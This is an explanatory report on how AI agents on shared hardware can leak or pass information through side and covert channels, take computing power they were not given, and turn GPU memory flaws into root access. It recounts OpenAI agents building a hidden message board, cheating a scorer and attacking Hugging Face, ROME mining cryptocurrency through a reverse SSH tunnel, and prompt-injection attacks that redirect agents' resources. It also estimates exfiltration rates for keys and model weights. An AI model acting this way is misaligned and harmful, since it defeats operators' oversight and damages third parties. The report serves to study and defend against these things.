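SCAgent searched for side channels because researchers told it to. An automated search can also come to depend on a physical effect that its designers never considered. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes one such search. Its goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal at a chosen frequency. The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the ones that score best. The algorithm connected ten transistors into candidate circuits on a real circuit board and measured each circuit's output.

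Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. These circuits could score well because the scoring rule rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. Layzell had added that reward because the search made no progress without it.

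Other circuits depended on other equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them, and others stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

The algorithm had no information about radios. It kept whatever raised the score, and because it tested real hardware, anything that affected the hardware could affect the result. A language-model agent instead writes software and chooses what to try. But MorphSched also scores its schedulers by measurements on real machines, so a scheduler could come to depend on a quirk of the test machine. In one of Layzell's oscillators, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Repeating a benchmark on a second machine is an easy way to catch the same problem in software.

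The evidence shows that language models can find side-channel leaks when directed to, but none of these studies tested whether a deployed agent would look for or use them unprompted during ordinary work. Xu and colleagues set SCAgent's goal and described the attacker's permissions in its instructions. SchedCP and MorphSched read processor measurements because their tasks required it.

### What it costs to restrict measurements

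Removing the readings would stop the attacks that depend on them, but programmers need the readings to make software faster. Data centres also use processors' energy figures to manage power across racks of servers. Tarara complains in *RAPL, SGX and energy filtering* that the response to PLATYPUS "nerfed" a tool people rely on to measure software's energy use.

Restrictions can also have side effects. After Linux limited energy readings to root, temperature-control services kept working because they already ran as root. Other monitoring tools now have to run as root to get the readings, which gives them far more control over the machine than they need.

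The table compares the main defences. The figures for GPU memory come from tests with 50 websites, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Defence | Effect on attacks | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Only administrators can read counters or energy figures | Blocks ordinary accounts, but not root or the hypervisor | Profiling and energy tools need extra permissions |
| Less frequent readings | Weak: about 40% of website identifications from GPU memory were still right, and SCAgent still identified over 98% of apps | Short events disappear |
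| Coarser readings | Strong for GPU memory: correct website identifications fell to about 7% | Small changes disappear |
| Random noise | SCAgent's accuracy for websites fell to nearly 30%, against 1% for guessing | Intel's 2021 version typically changed one-second readings by less than 2%, and 100-millisecond readings by 5–15% |
| Fixed clock speed | Stopped Hertzbleed in the researchers' tests, but may not on every machine | Significantly slower processor |

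Noise and coarser readings do little harm to a monitor that needs only averages over a second or more, but they are a bigger problem for a developer studying events that last a few milliseconds.

If the system allows separate permissions, an operator can give precise readings to the monitoring software but not to the agent. An agent that tunes software needs precise readings too, so the simplest solution is to run it on a machine without other users' programs or secrets, where the measurements reveal little.

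## Can isolated agents pass messages through shared machines?

In a side channel, a program gives away information by accident. If one program deliberately produces the same kind of effect and another measures it, they have a covert channel, a means of communication built from something not meant to carry messages. A covert channel lets agents in separate sandboxes exchange answers, passwords or plans, which the operators who run them usually assume is impossible.

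Researchers have sent data between GPUs this way at tens of thousands of bits per second. In the best-documented case involving AI agents, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a much simpler method in 2026, exchanging written notes through a software service they all used.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. Blocking access to files is not enough, because the program needs some access to do its work. Leaks are also hard to notice because, unlike errors that produce wrong answers, they usually leave no evidence.

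Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. In a storage channel, the program changes something that another program can read, such as a temporary file or even just whether a file is open. In a legitimate channel, the program hides extra information in an output that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for using the program. The last group consists of effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the machine, which another program can notice because its own work slows down.

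Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for this last group. Later writers usually call these timing channels and use "covert channel" for storage channels as well.

Any shared resource can become a channel if one program can affect it and another can notice the effect. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) gives examples from operating systems of the time. The identification numbers assigned to new programs could carry 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. A shared table of files in use could carry about 48 bits per second on an IBM personal computer.

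Interference from other programs slows such a channel but doesn't close it. Lampson points out that a suitable code can get a message through reliably even if the sender's effect on the receiver is tiny, as long as it isn't zero.

Forbidding the confined program from calling any other program would solve the problem completely, but Lampson considered this impractical because even reading a disk or taking turns on the processor involves the operating system. A second option is to trust the operating system to hold the program's visible effects to a pattern the customer has chosen, slowing the program down if necessary. This can take a lot of resources. A customer who can accept some leakage can instead limit how fast information escapes, which takes fewer resources.

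### A channel between GPUs

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a covert channel over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. One program sent data to another on a different GPU in the same server or virtual machine, and neither had root access. Running the programs on different GPUs did not isolate them because they still shared the link.

On a Google Cloud machine with V100 GPUs, the channel carried 70.59 kilobits per second, with 4.78% of the bits wrong. On the researchers' own server, which had older P100 GPUs, it carried 60.71 kilobits per second, with 1.86% wrong. A second version used NVIDIA's performance counters and carried less than 2 kilobits per second. An administrator can block that version by restricting access to the counters, but the faster version does not need them.

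The same link also worked as a side channel. A spying program tried to recognise which of 18 applications another user was running. Eight were molecular simulations and ten were neural networks in training. With two GPUs on Google's machine, the program's F1 score, which counts both missed and false identifications, was 97.8% using the performance counters and 96.8% without them. When the application spread over eight GPUs, the scores dropped to 85.4% with the counters and 73.4% without.

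Some information also crossed between virtual machines. A spy program in one virtual machine identified which of 50 cartoon characters a program in another was drawing, with an F1 score of 88.6%. The virtual machines had separate GPUs and did not communicate, but a physical link connected the GPUs. The spy program needed access to the link's performance counters. The usual driver restriction on those counters helps little because cloud customers normally control the driver in their own virtual machine.

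In this last experiment, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated only a side channel and did not send messages between virtual machines. They created both virtual machines inside a four-GPU machine they had rented, so the result does not show that Google would place two customers on linked GPUs. The P100 and V100 use the first two generations of NVLink, and the researchers left the A100's newer links and switches for future work. Operators with recent GPUs therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the leak persists on their hardware.

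### How much could such a channel carry?

Errors reduce the amount of useful information, because the sender has to add extra bits so that the receiver can correct mistakes. If each bit has the same independent chance *p* of arriving wrong, the most that the channel can carry is

capacity = raw rate × (1 − H(*p*)), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

H, the share of the raw rate that goes to correcting errors, is about 0.277 at an error rate of 4.78%. That leaves 72.3% of the raw 70.59 kilobits per second, or about 51 kilobits per second. The true figure may be lower because the researchers also counted missing and extra bits as errors, and those are harder to correct than flipped bits.

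The table shows how long different secrets would take at this rate and at two much lower ones.

| Secret | 51 kilobits per second | 100 bits per second | 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 5 milliseconds | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Message of 200 characters | 0.03 seconds | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Document of 1 megabyte | 2.6 minutes | 22 hours | 3 months |
| Model weights of 1 terabyte | 5 years | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |

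A rate limit therefore protects large data. The weights of a big model (the trained values that make it work) would take years to get out through this channel, although a small model of 8 gigabytes would take about two weeks. Encryption keys, passwords and short instructions could get through at any of these rates. A limit helps protect a key only if the key expires before all of it gets out, which takes about four minutes at 1 bit per second.

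These times are for a single channel. Gligor recommends also considering channels that programs use together, so a limit has to apply to their total. However, the NVLink channel only moves data between GPUs in the same machine. To steal data, the receiving program would still need a way to send it out of the machine.

The two lower rates in the table come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's 1985 standard for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The guideline classes rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. It also advises that, where possible, systems be able to record the use of any channel that can exceed one bit in ten seconds.

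By that standard, the NVLink channel is about 500 times over the threshold for "high". The Orange Book applied to systems for classified or other sensitive data, and few operators of GPU clusters have to meet anything like it. NIST's current catalogue of security controls includes SC-31, under which organisations look for covert channels and estimate their maximum rates. But according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, none of NIST's standard sets of controls includes it, not even the set for high-impact systems, so an organisation has to choose to add it.

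### The message board among OpenAI's agents

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training several research models as agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and most were supposed to work alone. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally so agents would not have to contact the public internet. Many used the same login.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" A day later, other agents exploring the service began to find these notes and write their own. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents needed no security flaw to leave and read notes, because they used the login they had.

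OpenAI believes the idea came from training in which models learn to cooperate through an official tool. In rare cases, an agent without that tool would leave a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find it and conclude that other agents were present. OpenAI based this explanation on a later review of the models' written reasoning, so it is a plausible inference rather than an experimental result. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

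By 4 July, the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI removed the shared login and rebuilt the service, which erased the notes. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave text, using folder names. This required only the permissions an agent needs to install packages.

The second board grew much faster. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours and sent over 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents in the same incident also gained control of hosts and clusters.

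These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from this unsolved group. Many early messages were questions and requests for help, but in most later ones agents shared ways to cheat. They had worked out the answers without doing the tasks, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got them, so much of their joint work went into fooling that check.

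By working together, the agents could run experiments that a lone agent could not. Some risked failing their own task so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, issued about 10% of the assignments on the board. But cooperation often broke down, and some agents ignored requests to stop interfering with others' work. The effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check.

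The numbers are approximate. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI models that were often unreliable. A small part of the communication was missing from their data. They looked almost entirely at the days after 7 July, so the account of May and June comes only from OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI missed its significance

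People at OpenAI saw the message board at least twice before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed an agent using the board and forbidden internet access in late May, but nobody understood the wider implications. On 27 June, a security tool flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

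When the service failed in July, the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of Artifactory. They treated the problem as a break-in and fixed the flaw behind it. The response leaders did not know about the board or what the communication meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI connected the events on 20 July, after another alert, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to pass messages.

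Each warning looked like a familiar problem, such as a scan, an outage or a stolen privilege. OpenAI now says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is writing rules under which unauthorised coordination between agents is enough to trigger an escalation.

The channel was entirely in software. In Lampson's terms it was a storage channel, because one agent wrote data that another read. The agents did not have to measure any physical effect, and their messages were in abbreviated English that a person could read. Software and hardware channels therefore need different defences. Isolating the GPUs would not have stopped the notes, which went through the package service, and closing that service would not block a channel over NVLink.

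The case also shows that agents need little channel capacity to coordinate. The messages that Wijk and colleagues reproduce in full are about 200 characters long. If that length was typical, 70,000 messages over a little more than five days come to about 240 bits per second for all 1,200 agents combined, excluding any larger files. The NVLink channel could carry 200 times as much. Very short messages can also matter. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another replied with "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

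### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to give isolated agents no shared resources. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from these sandboxes, put every agent in a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing network traffic. These restrictions are inconvenient because agents often need to install software packages.

Giving each agent a separate login shows which agent did what, but it doesn't stop agents from passing messages. OpenAI had already removed the shared login when the second board appeared. Removing permission to write files may not be enough either, because a request to read something can leave a trace that others can find. Artifactory keeps copies of the packages that agents request, and even before anyone had left a message, agents could see from these copies what others had fetched. An operator who needs real isolation could give each agent its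 own copy of the package collection, though this takes more storage and maintenance than separate logins.

The equivalent for hardware is partitioning, or dividing a resource so that each program has its own part. Gligor notes that the parts may then sit idle while other programs wait. Some components, such as the shared connections inside a computer, can't be divided. Programs can instead take turns using them, so that only those allowed to communicate run at the same time. In the worst case, this leaves all but one processor idle. The NVLink hardware that Zhang and colleagues studied does not support the kind of partitioning that other researchers have proposed for single GPUs. A practical alternative is to give each agent, or each group of agents that may communicate, a whole server with all its linked GPUs, although some of the GPUs will go unused.

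Adding noise and delays slows the channel while keeping the resource shared. One method, "fuzzy time", makes the clock that programs can read less precise, and it slowed a VAX computer by only 5–6%. Another runs extra programs that disturb the channel, which can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity but also slows legitimate work. A 75% cut would still leave the NVLink channel with about 13 kilobits per second, enough to send a 256-bit key in 20 milliseconds. Fuzzy time also hinders developers who need precise timing, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a program can build its own timer if the system doesn't provide a precise one.

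Auditing means recording how agents use shared resources and looking for signs of communication. It slows the machines only slightly, but it detects messages without preventing them. Auditing a hardware channel would mean watching for unusual traffic on the links, and the existing tool Zhang and colleagues discuss works only on single GPUs. Written notes are much easier to find. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which checks models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Monitoring also requires someone with the authority to stop the run. In June, the responders had found the message board but let the test continue.

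## Can an agent take computing power it was not given?

Agents on shared machines can use them for work that nobody assigned. In December 2025, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training. An agent that works under a person's login can also use that person's share of a cluster for the wrong task, using only commands that the cluster allows.

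### How clusters divide computing power

To use a large cluster, a person submits a job to the scheduler and states how many machines it needs and for how long. The scheduler charges the job to an account, which often belongs to a project with a fixed budget of GPU-hours. A job that runs on eight GPUs for ten hours uses 80 GPU-hours. A quota caps how much computing power a user or project can use at once or over a longer period. When machines are scarce, jobs with higher priority start first, and many clusters lower the priority of people who have recently used a lot. Administrators can also reserve machines for a particular group or deadline.

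These rules all apply to accounts, so an agent that logs in with a person's credentials gets that person's budget, place in the queue and access to reserved machines. Li (2026) points out in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* that researchers often belong to several projects with separate budgets, so an agent repairing a job in one project may be able to charge new jobs to another. People already run agents under their own accounts. Aalto Scientific Computing in Finland has published guidance for users who run Claude Code and Codex on its Triton cluster, including to manage Slurm jobs.

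An agent with an ordinary account can exceed its quota or jump the queue only if it exploits a flaw in the scheduler or gains administrator access. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's clusters in July 2026. Diverting computing power from its assigned purpose to another is much easier. OpenAI found that agents in the same incident had pooled the computing power of separate test runs.

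### The ROME case

*Let It Flow* (2025) is the developers' own account of building ROME, an agent with about 30 billion parameters for programming and similar work. During reinforcement learning, ROME attempted tasks in sandboxes and earned a reward only if its work passed all of a task's tests. The software that managed the sandboxes also restricted each one's network access.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of rule violations from servers used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times over several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and saw that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and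 running code. They also found in the agent's logs that it had started those actions itself.

The agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside the network that lets an outside computer send commands back through it. Firewalls that block only incoming connections do not stop such a tunnel. None of the tasks asked for or required mining or a tunnel.

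The team responded mainly by changing the training data. It added security traps to otherwise ordinary tasks, such as a coding task in which altering protected system files looked like a shortcut, and trained ROME on examples of completing these tasks safely. Axios's *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team also tightened the agent's restrictions.

The team does not report how many GPUs the agent used in the incident, how long it used them, or who received the proceeds. They also do not identify the outside computer, or explain how traffic got past the network restrictions and how an agent in a sandbox came to control GPUs. They do not say whether the behaviour stopped after the new training.

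The description also reproduces none of the agent's commands or reasoning, so the cause is hard to establish. The agent may have decided to mine, followed an instruction hidden in a file, or run a package that contained a miner. The team built many of its tasks from public code, which could have contained such an instruction or package. The team writes that the agent acted "proactively", which makes it more likely that the agent decided to mine but does not rule out the other explanations.

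### Why an agent might take more than its share

One explanation comes from Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give computing power as an example of such a resource in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general idea, now known as the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

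*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power mathematically as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. To see why power is useful, consider a toy example in which an agent can go through one of two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second offers a choice of three others. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the four outcomes, the second door is better for three goals out of four. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, it is better for 99 goals out of 100. Extra computing power is like the second door because it keeps more options open.

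The example assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, that its goal could equally well be anything, and that opening the second door has no drawbacks. A trained model does not choose perfectly, its training favours some goals over others, and taking GPUs without permission may get it shut down. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support the usual case that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a core of the thesis but proves that not all of an agent's options can be ranked by how much power they give. For example, an agent might have to choose between more GPUs and wider network access when neither gives it more power for every purpose. The thesis then does not predict what the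 agent will do.

A simpler explanation is that agents learn this behaviour in training. A model that is rewarded whenever it finishes a task learns to use whatever helps it finish, including things it was not meant to use. In one training task described by OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had root access, and used that to take control of the machine and change the time. It received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Over one training run, OpenAI's models probed their surroundings in this way more and more often.

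The two explanations predict different patterns. An agent that seeks computing power because it is useful for almost anything should also take it during easy tasks if doing so involves little effort or risk, while one that has learned to finish tasks by any means should overreach mostly when a task is hard or broken. OpenAI found the second pattern, with its models probing their surroundings most when the expected tools or internet access did not work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes the same tendency across companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits to complete them or appear to complete them, but METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

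Most of the evidence favours the plainer explanation, but the July incident at OpenAI, which came after METR's report, complicates it. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. One reasoned that "our task doesn't benefit" from helping another agent, but that the group might still find a method everyone could use. This behaviour is closer to what Omohundro predicted, even though it began with attempts to solve tasks that may have been impossible. Training on finishing tasks may therefore produce a more general habit of gathering resources.

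ROME does not fit either explanation well. Mining could not help it pass a programming test, and there is no sign that the agent used the proceeds for anything. The reward may still have encouraged mining by accident. In the final version of ROME's training method, every step of a successful attempt receives credit equal to

credit = γᵏ × final reward,

where *k* is the number of steps remaining before the end and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A "step" here is everything the model writes up to its next tool call. The formula does not ask whether a step contributed to the success. If ROME mined during an attempt that also passed the tests, training would have reinforced the mining along with the useful work. This could explain how mining persisted, but not how it began. The team calls it an "instrumental" side effect of training, but *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cautions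 that such behaviour does not establish that a model has a matching internal goal.

Taking computing power without permission would be more dangerous if agents could use it to keep running without human knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small hidden deployments, but could not have sustained them against a determined effort to shut them down. METR expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

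### Agents that spend their owner's share on someone else

An agent's training could lead it to take computing power it was not given, and so could an outsider. Li considers an outsider who uses prompt injection to redirect a user's agent on a supercomputer. The outsider has no root access or stolen password and cannot alter the model, but can influence a result file, a job's error messages, a tool's description or a message from another agent.

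An agent has to read error messages to repair a failed job. If the messages contain hidden instructions, the agent may submit unnecessary jobs or enlarge existing ones at the user's expense. Malicious text in a shared folder can also remain there for weeks before another user's agent reads it.

The scheduler and the operating system may permit every command in such an attack, because they check the user's account and have no record of the task. If a user asks an agent to find out why a job failed and the agent starts an unrelated simulation, the accounting records show a normal job run by that user. Even a complete log of the agent's commands does not show whether an action came from the user's request or from the poisoned text.

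Li's study analyses the threat but reports no tests. Its benchmark, TaskBound, was still under development in July 2026. Each scenario will pair a task with an explicit policy about what the task permits, and an automatic check will determine whether the agent broke that policy. The benchmark will also measure whether the agent can still do its job with a defence in place.

*Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar risk, though not on supercomputers. The researchers tested whether an attacker could get an agent to use its owner's resources for the attacker's benefit. In one example, a software project lets its agent test code on a GPU, and an outsider persuades the agent to train a personal model on that GPU. The benchmark has 900 prompts that attempt this kind of misuse, covering six kinds of resource, including computing hardware, spending limits, passwords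 and private documents. The agents worked in simulated environments, and the researchers judged whether an attack succeeded mainly by the agents' recorded actions rather than their claims.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when different models ran the OpenClaw agent.

| Model | All six kinds of resource | Computing hardware | Quotas, time and budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.6% | 81.0% | 90.9% |
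| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.1% | 76.9% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.8% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 70.0% | 55.3% | 79.3% |

The agents were fairly good at keeping a password secret but much worse at refusing to use it for a stranger. Attempts to make them hand over a resource or its password succeeded 62 to 84 percentage points less often than attempts to make them use the resource. An operator who tests only whether an agent leaks credentials therefore misses the larger risk.

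Zeng and colleagues also built a defence, ResGate. A small language model identifies which resources a request would use. Ordinary code then looks up the requester's verified identity in a fixed list of permissions, which the agent cannot change. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ResGate reduced the success rate of attacks from 84.1% to 23.6%, and that of attacks on computing hardware from 76.9% to 12.7%. Authorised tasks succeeded almost as often with ResGate (89.3%) as without it (90.4%). The best of three existing defences let 55.1% of attacks through and blocked many authorised tasks.

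ResGate checks only the initial request, before the agent starts work. It would probably miss the attack Li describes, in which an authorised user makes a harmless request and the malicious instruction appears later in an error message. Stopping this attack requires limits that still apply while the agent works.

### Limiting and tracing what an agent uses

A per-task quota is one such limit. Suppose a user has 10,000 GPU-hours and asks an agent to repair a job that should need about four. If the operator caps the task at ten, a redirected agent can waste at most 0.1% of the user's hours. The cap has to cover all jobs the agent starts, including those it charges to the user's other projects. A quota works best for routine tasks. Li notes that scientific work is often exploratory, so users may not know in advance what a task will need, and a tight cap would keep interrupting them.

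In the ROME case, the effect of a quota would have depended on where it applied. Programming tasks often need no GPU, so those sandboxes could have had a limit of zero GPUs. This would have prevented mining from inside them, and a log of refused requests would have revealed the attempt. The limit would not have applied if the agent reached the GPUs from outside its sandbox. A quota on the whole training job would probably not have revealed the mining, because the team had already assigned those GPUs to training.

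If each agent, and ideally each task, has its own identity, the operator can tell the agent's actions from its user's. The operator can also limit that identity to one project instead of everything the user can reach, and can withdraw it without locking the user out. To help catch hijacked agents, the operator also has to record the purpose of each task. A reviewer can then notice that an agent asked to read error messages has started a 200-GPU simulation. Separate identities add administrative work, since a busy user may start dozens of agents a day and each needs an account with suitable permissions.

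ROME's team had to match firewall alerts to training episodes by comparing timestamps. If each sandbox had used its own identity for network connections, the team could have traced the first alert to a particular episode and ruled out an outside attacker sooner, though this alone would not have stopped the mining.

Operators can also compare the scheduler's list of jobs with the machines' electricity use and bills. Eight GPUs rated at 700 watts use up to 56 kilowatt-hours in ten hours. If they used 40 kilowatt-hours while the scheduler listed them as idle, something ran without a job. Power readings are most useful when they come from a meter that the agent cannot influence. A cloud bill can reveal rented machines that appear in no job list, although it may arrive weeks later.

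This comparison is weaker when the unauthorised work runs inside a legitimate job, as ROME's apparently did. The list of jobs would have looked correct. The bill might have looked normal too if the team paid a fixed price for its GPUs, although the team says mining raised its costs. In this kind of training, many GPUs have little to do while a few long attempts finish, and mining on them would have noticeably raised their power draw. On busy GPUs, mining would mainly have slowed the training. The team could have checked for a slowdown by tracking completed attempts per GPU-hour, but ordinary technical problems also cause slowdowns.

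The firewall caught ROME because a miner has to contact other computers to earn anything. An agent that used extra GPUs to work on its own task might send no unusual traffic, in which case the operator would have to rely on quotas and usage records to detect it.

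## How do flaws in chips, drivers and firmware turn limited access into full control?

Quotas, accounts and sandboxes work only if the hardware and drivers beneath them behave as their designers intended. In 2026, three research teams showed that a program without administrative rights could take full control of a computer by disturbing the memory of its NVIDIA workstation GPU. The program needed only permission to run code on the GPU, which an agent that works on AI software usually has. These are laboratory results, but human attackers have exploited a flaw in the management controllers of real servers.

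### How Rowhammer works

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. Reading any data in a row activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If a program activates the same row thousands of times before the next refresh, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. This effect is called Rowhammer. The program never accesses the data it changes, so the usual checks on memory access do not stop it.

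The effect became easier to produce as manufacturers packed memory cells more tightly. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of activations needed fell from 139,000 in an older type of computer memory to 4,800 in a later type for mobile devices. Many newer memory chips are designed to detect rows that a program activates unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but they can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around this defence.

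A random bit flip usually causes only an error. An attacker gains power by getting important data stored in a memory cell that is easy to flip. The most useful target is a page table, which determines which memory a program can use. If a flip changes an address in this table, the program may gain access to memory that belongs to someone else.

### From damaged models to control of the host

GPUHammer, published in 2025, was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The researchers used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. Their attack program ran from an ordinary account and shared the GPU with the victim's program. It caused only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested.

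A single bit flip cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%. The models stored their weights as 16-bit numbers, in which some bits set the number's size. Flipping the most significant of those bits can multiply a weight by 65,536, turning 0.5 into 32,768. The attack broke the separation between two users' data on the GPU but did not reach the rest of the computer.

In spring 2026, two independent teams went further with attacks called GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both attacks altered page tables in the GPU's memory, which gave an ordinary user's program access to all of that memory. Because a GPU can also read and write the host's main memory directly, the program could then reach the host's memory too and gain root access.

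In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards for the weakness. Bits flipped on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards but on none of the eight cards from the next generation, Ada. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that GeForge also worked on the RTX 3060, a gaming card.

The IOMMU, which limits a device's access to main memory, blocks the last step of both attacks. *GPU Memory Exploits*, by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, reports that GeForge can reach the host's memory only when the IOMMU is off. With it on, the attacker still controls everything in the GPU's memory, including other users' models and data.

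A third attack from that spring, GPUBreach, obtained root on the host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU use the areas of main memory where it exchanges information with its driver. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that the driver trusted what the GPU wrote there. By changing that information, a hijacked GPU could make the driver, which runs with the kernel's privileges, write to memory it should not have changed. Earlier researchers had to attach custom malicious devices to the computer to get past the IOMMU, whereas GPUBreach needs only an ordinary program and the GPU already installed.

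Using GPUBreach on an RTX A6000, the researchers obtained root, stole a secret key from NVIDIA's software for quantum-resistant encryption, and copied a language model's weights from GPU memory. They also changed one instruction in a widely used NVIDIA math library, which reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the model's weights would not reveal that change.

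GPUBreach applies to workstations and to containers that share a GPU. The researchers did not focus on GPUs that operators divide among virtual machines. They recommend that the driver treat all data from the GPU as untrusted and check it before use. These checks would block the attack's route to the host but would not protect other data in GPU memory.

### Why error correction stopped being enough

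NVIDIA's main advice after GPUHammer was to turn on error correction (ECC), which prevented all four of the attacks described so far. On the affected workstation cards, the GPU stores one extra byte of checking information for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a different place, in which case the GPU changes a correct bit and reports no serious error.

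Many operators leave ECC off because it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that supplied vulnerable card models with ECC off by default.

To get past ECC, an attacker needs at least two flips in the same 16-byte block. If flips occur at random places, the expected number of pairs is roughly

pairs per gigabyte = *f*² / 2*N*,

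where *f* is the number of flips per gigabyte and *N* is the number of blocks per gigabyte, about 67 million. The researchers behind GDDRHammer found 758 flips per gigabyte in one detailed test. The formula then gives 0.004 pairs per gigabyte, or about 0.2 on an entire 48-gigabyte card. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, 500 times as many flips would produce 250,000 times as many pairs.

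Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) achieved an increase of that size in *GPUThor*. Their attack disturbs the memory more intensely than earlier ones and needs only an ordinary account that can run GPU programs. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. On the A5000, the formula predicts about 270 pairs in the quarter of a gigabyte they tested. They found 306, as well as two groups of three flips.

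They then turned ECC on, but only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider of the other cards did not offer the option. The GPU crashed about once an hour. Restarting a server in a cloud data centre can take up to 20 minutes, so such an attack could keep the GPU out of service for more than five hours a day. Within 18 hours, the card had recorded enough memory failures to qualify for replacement as defective.

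GPUThor also reports two attacks that obtained root on the host with ECC on. The first used pairs of bit flips. The GPU detected these errors and shut down the program, but only after the program had changed the host's memory. This attack works only with the IOMMU off, which GPUThor says is common on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The second used three flips that ECC "repaired" incorrectly without raising an alarm, and it worked even with the IOMMU on. The researchers found only one suitable group of three, so the evidence that an attack can defeat ECC and the IOMMU at once comes from one memory error on one card.

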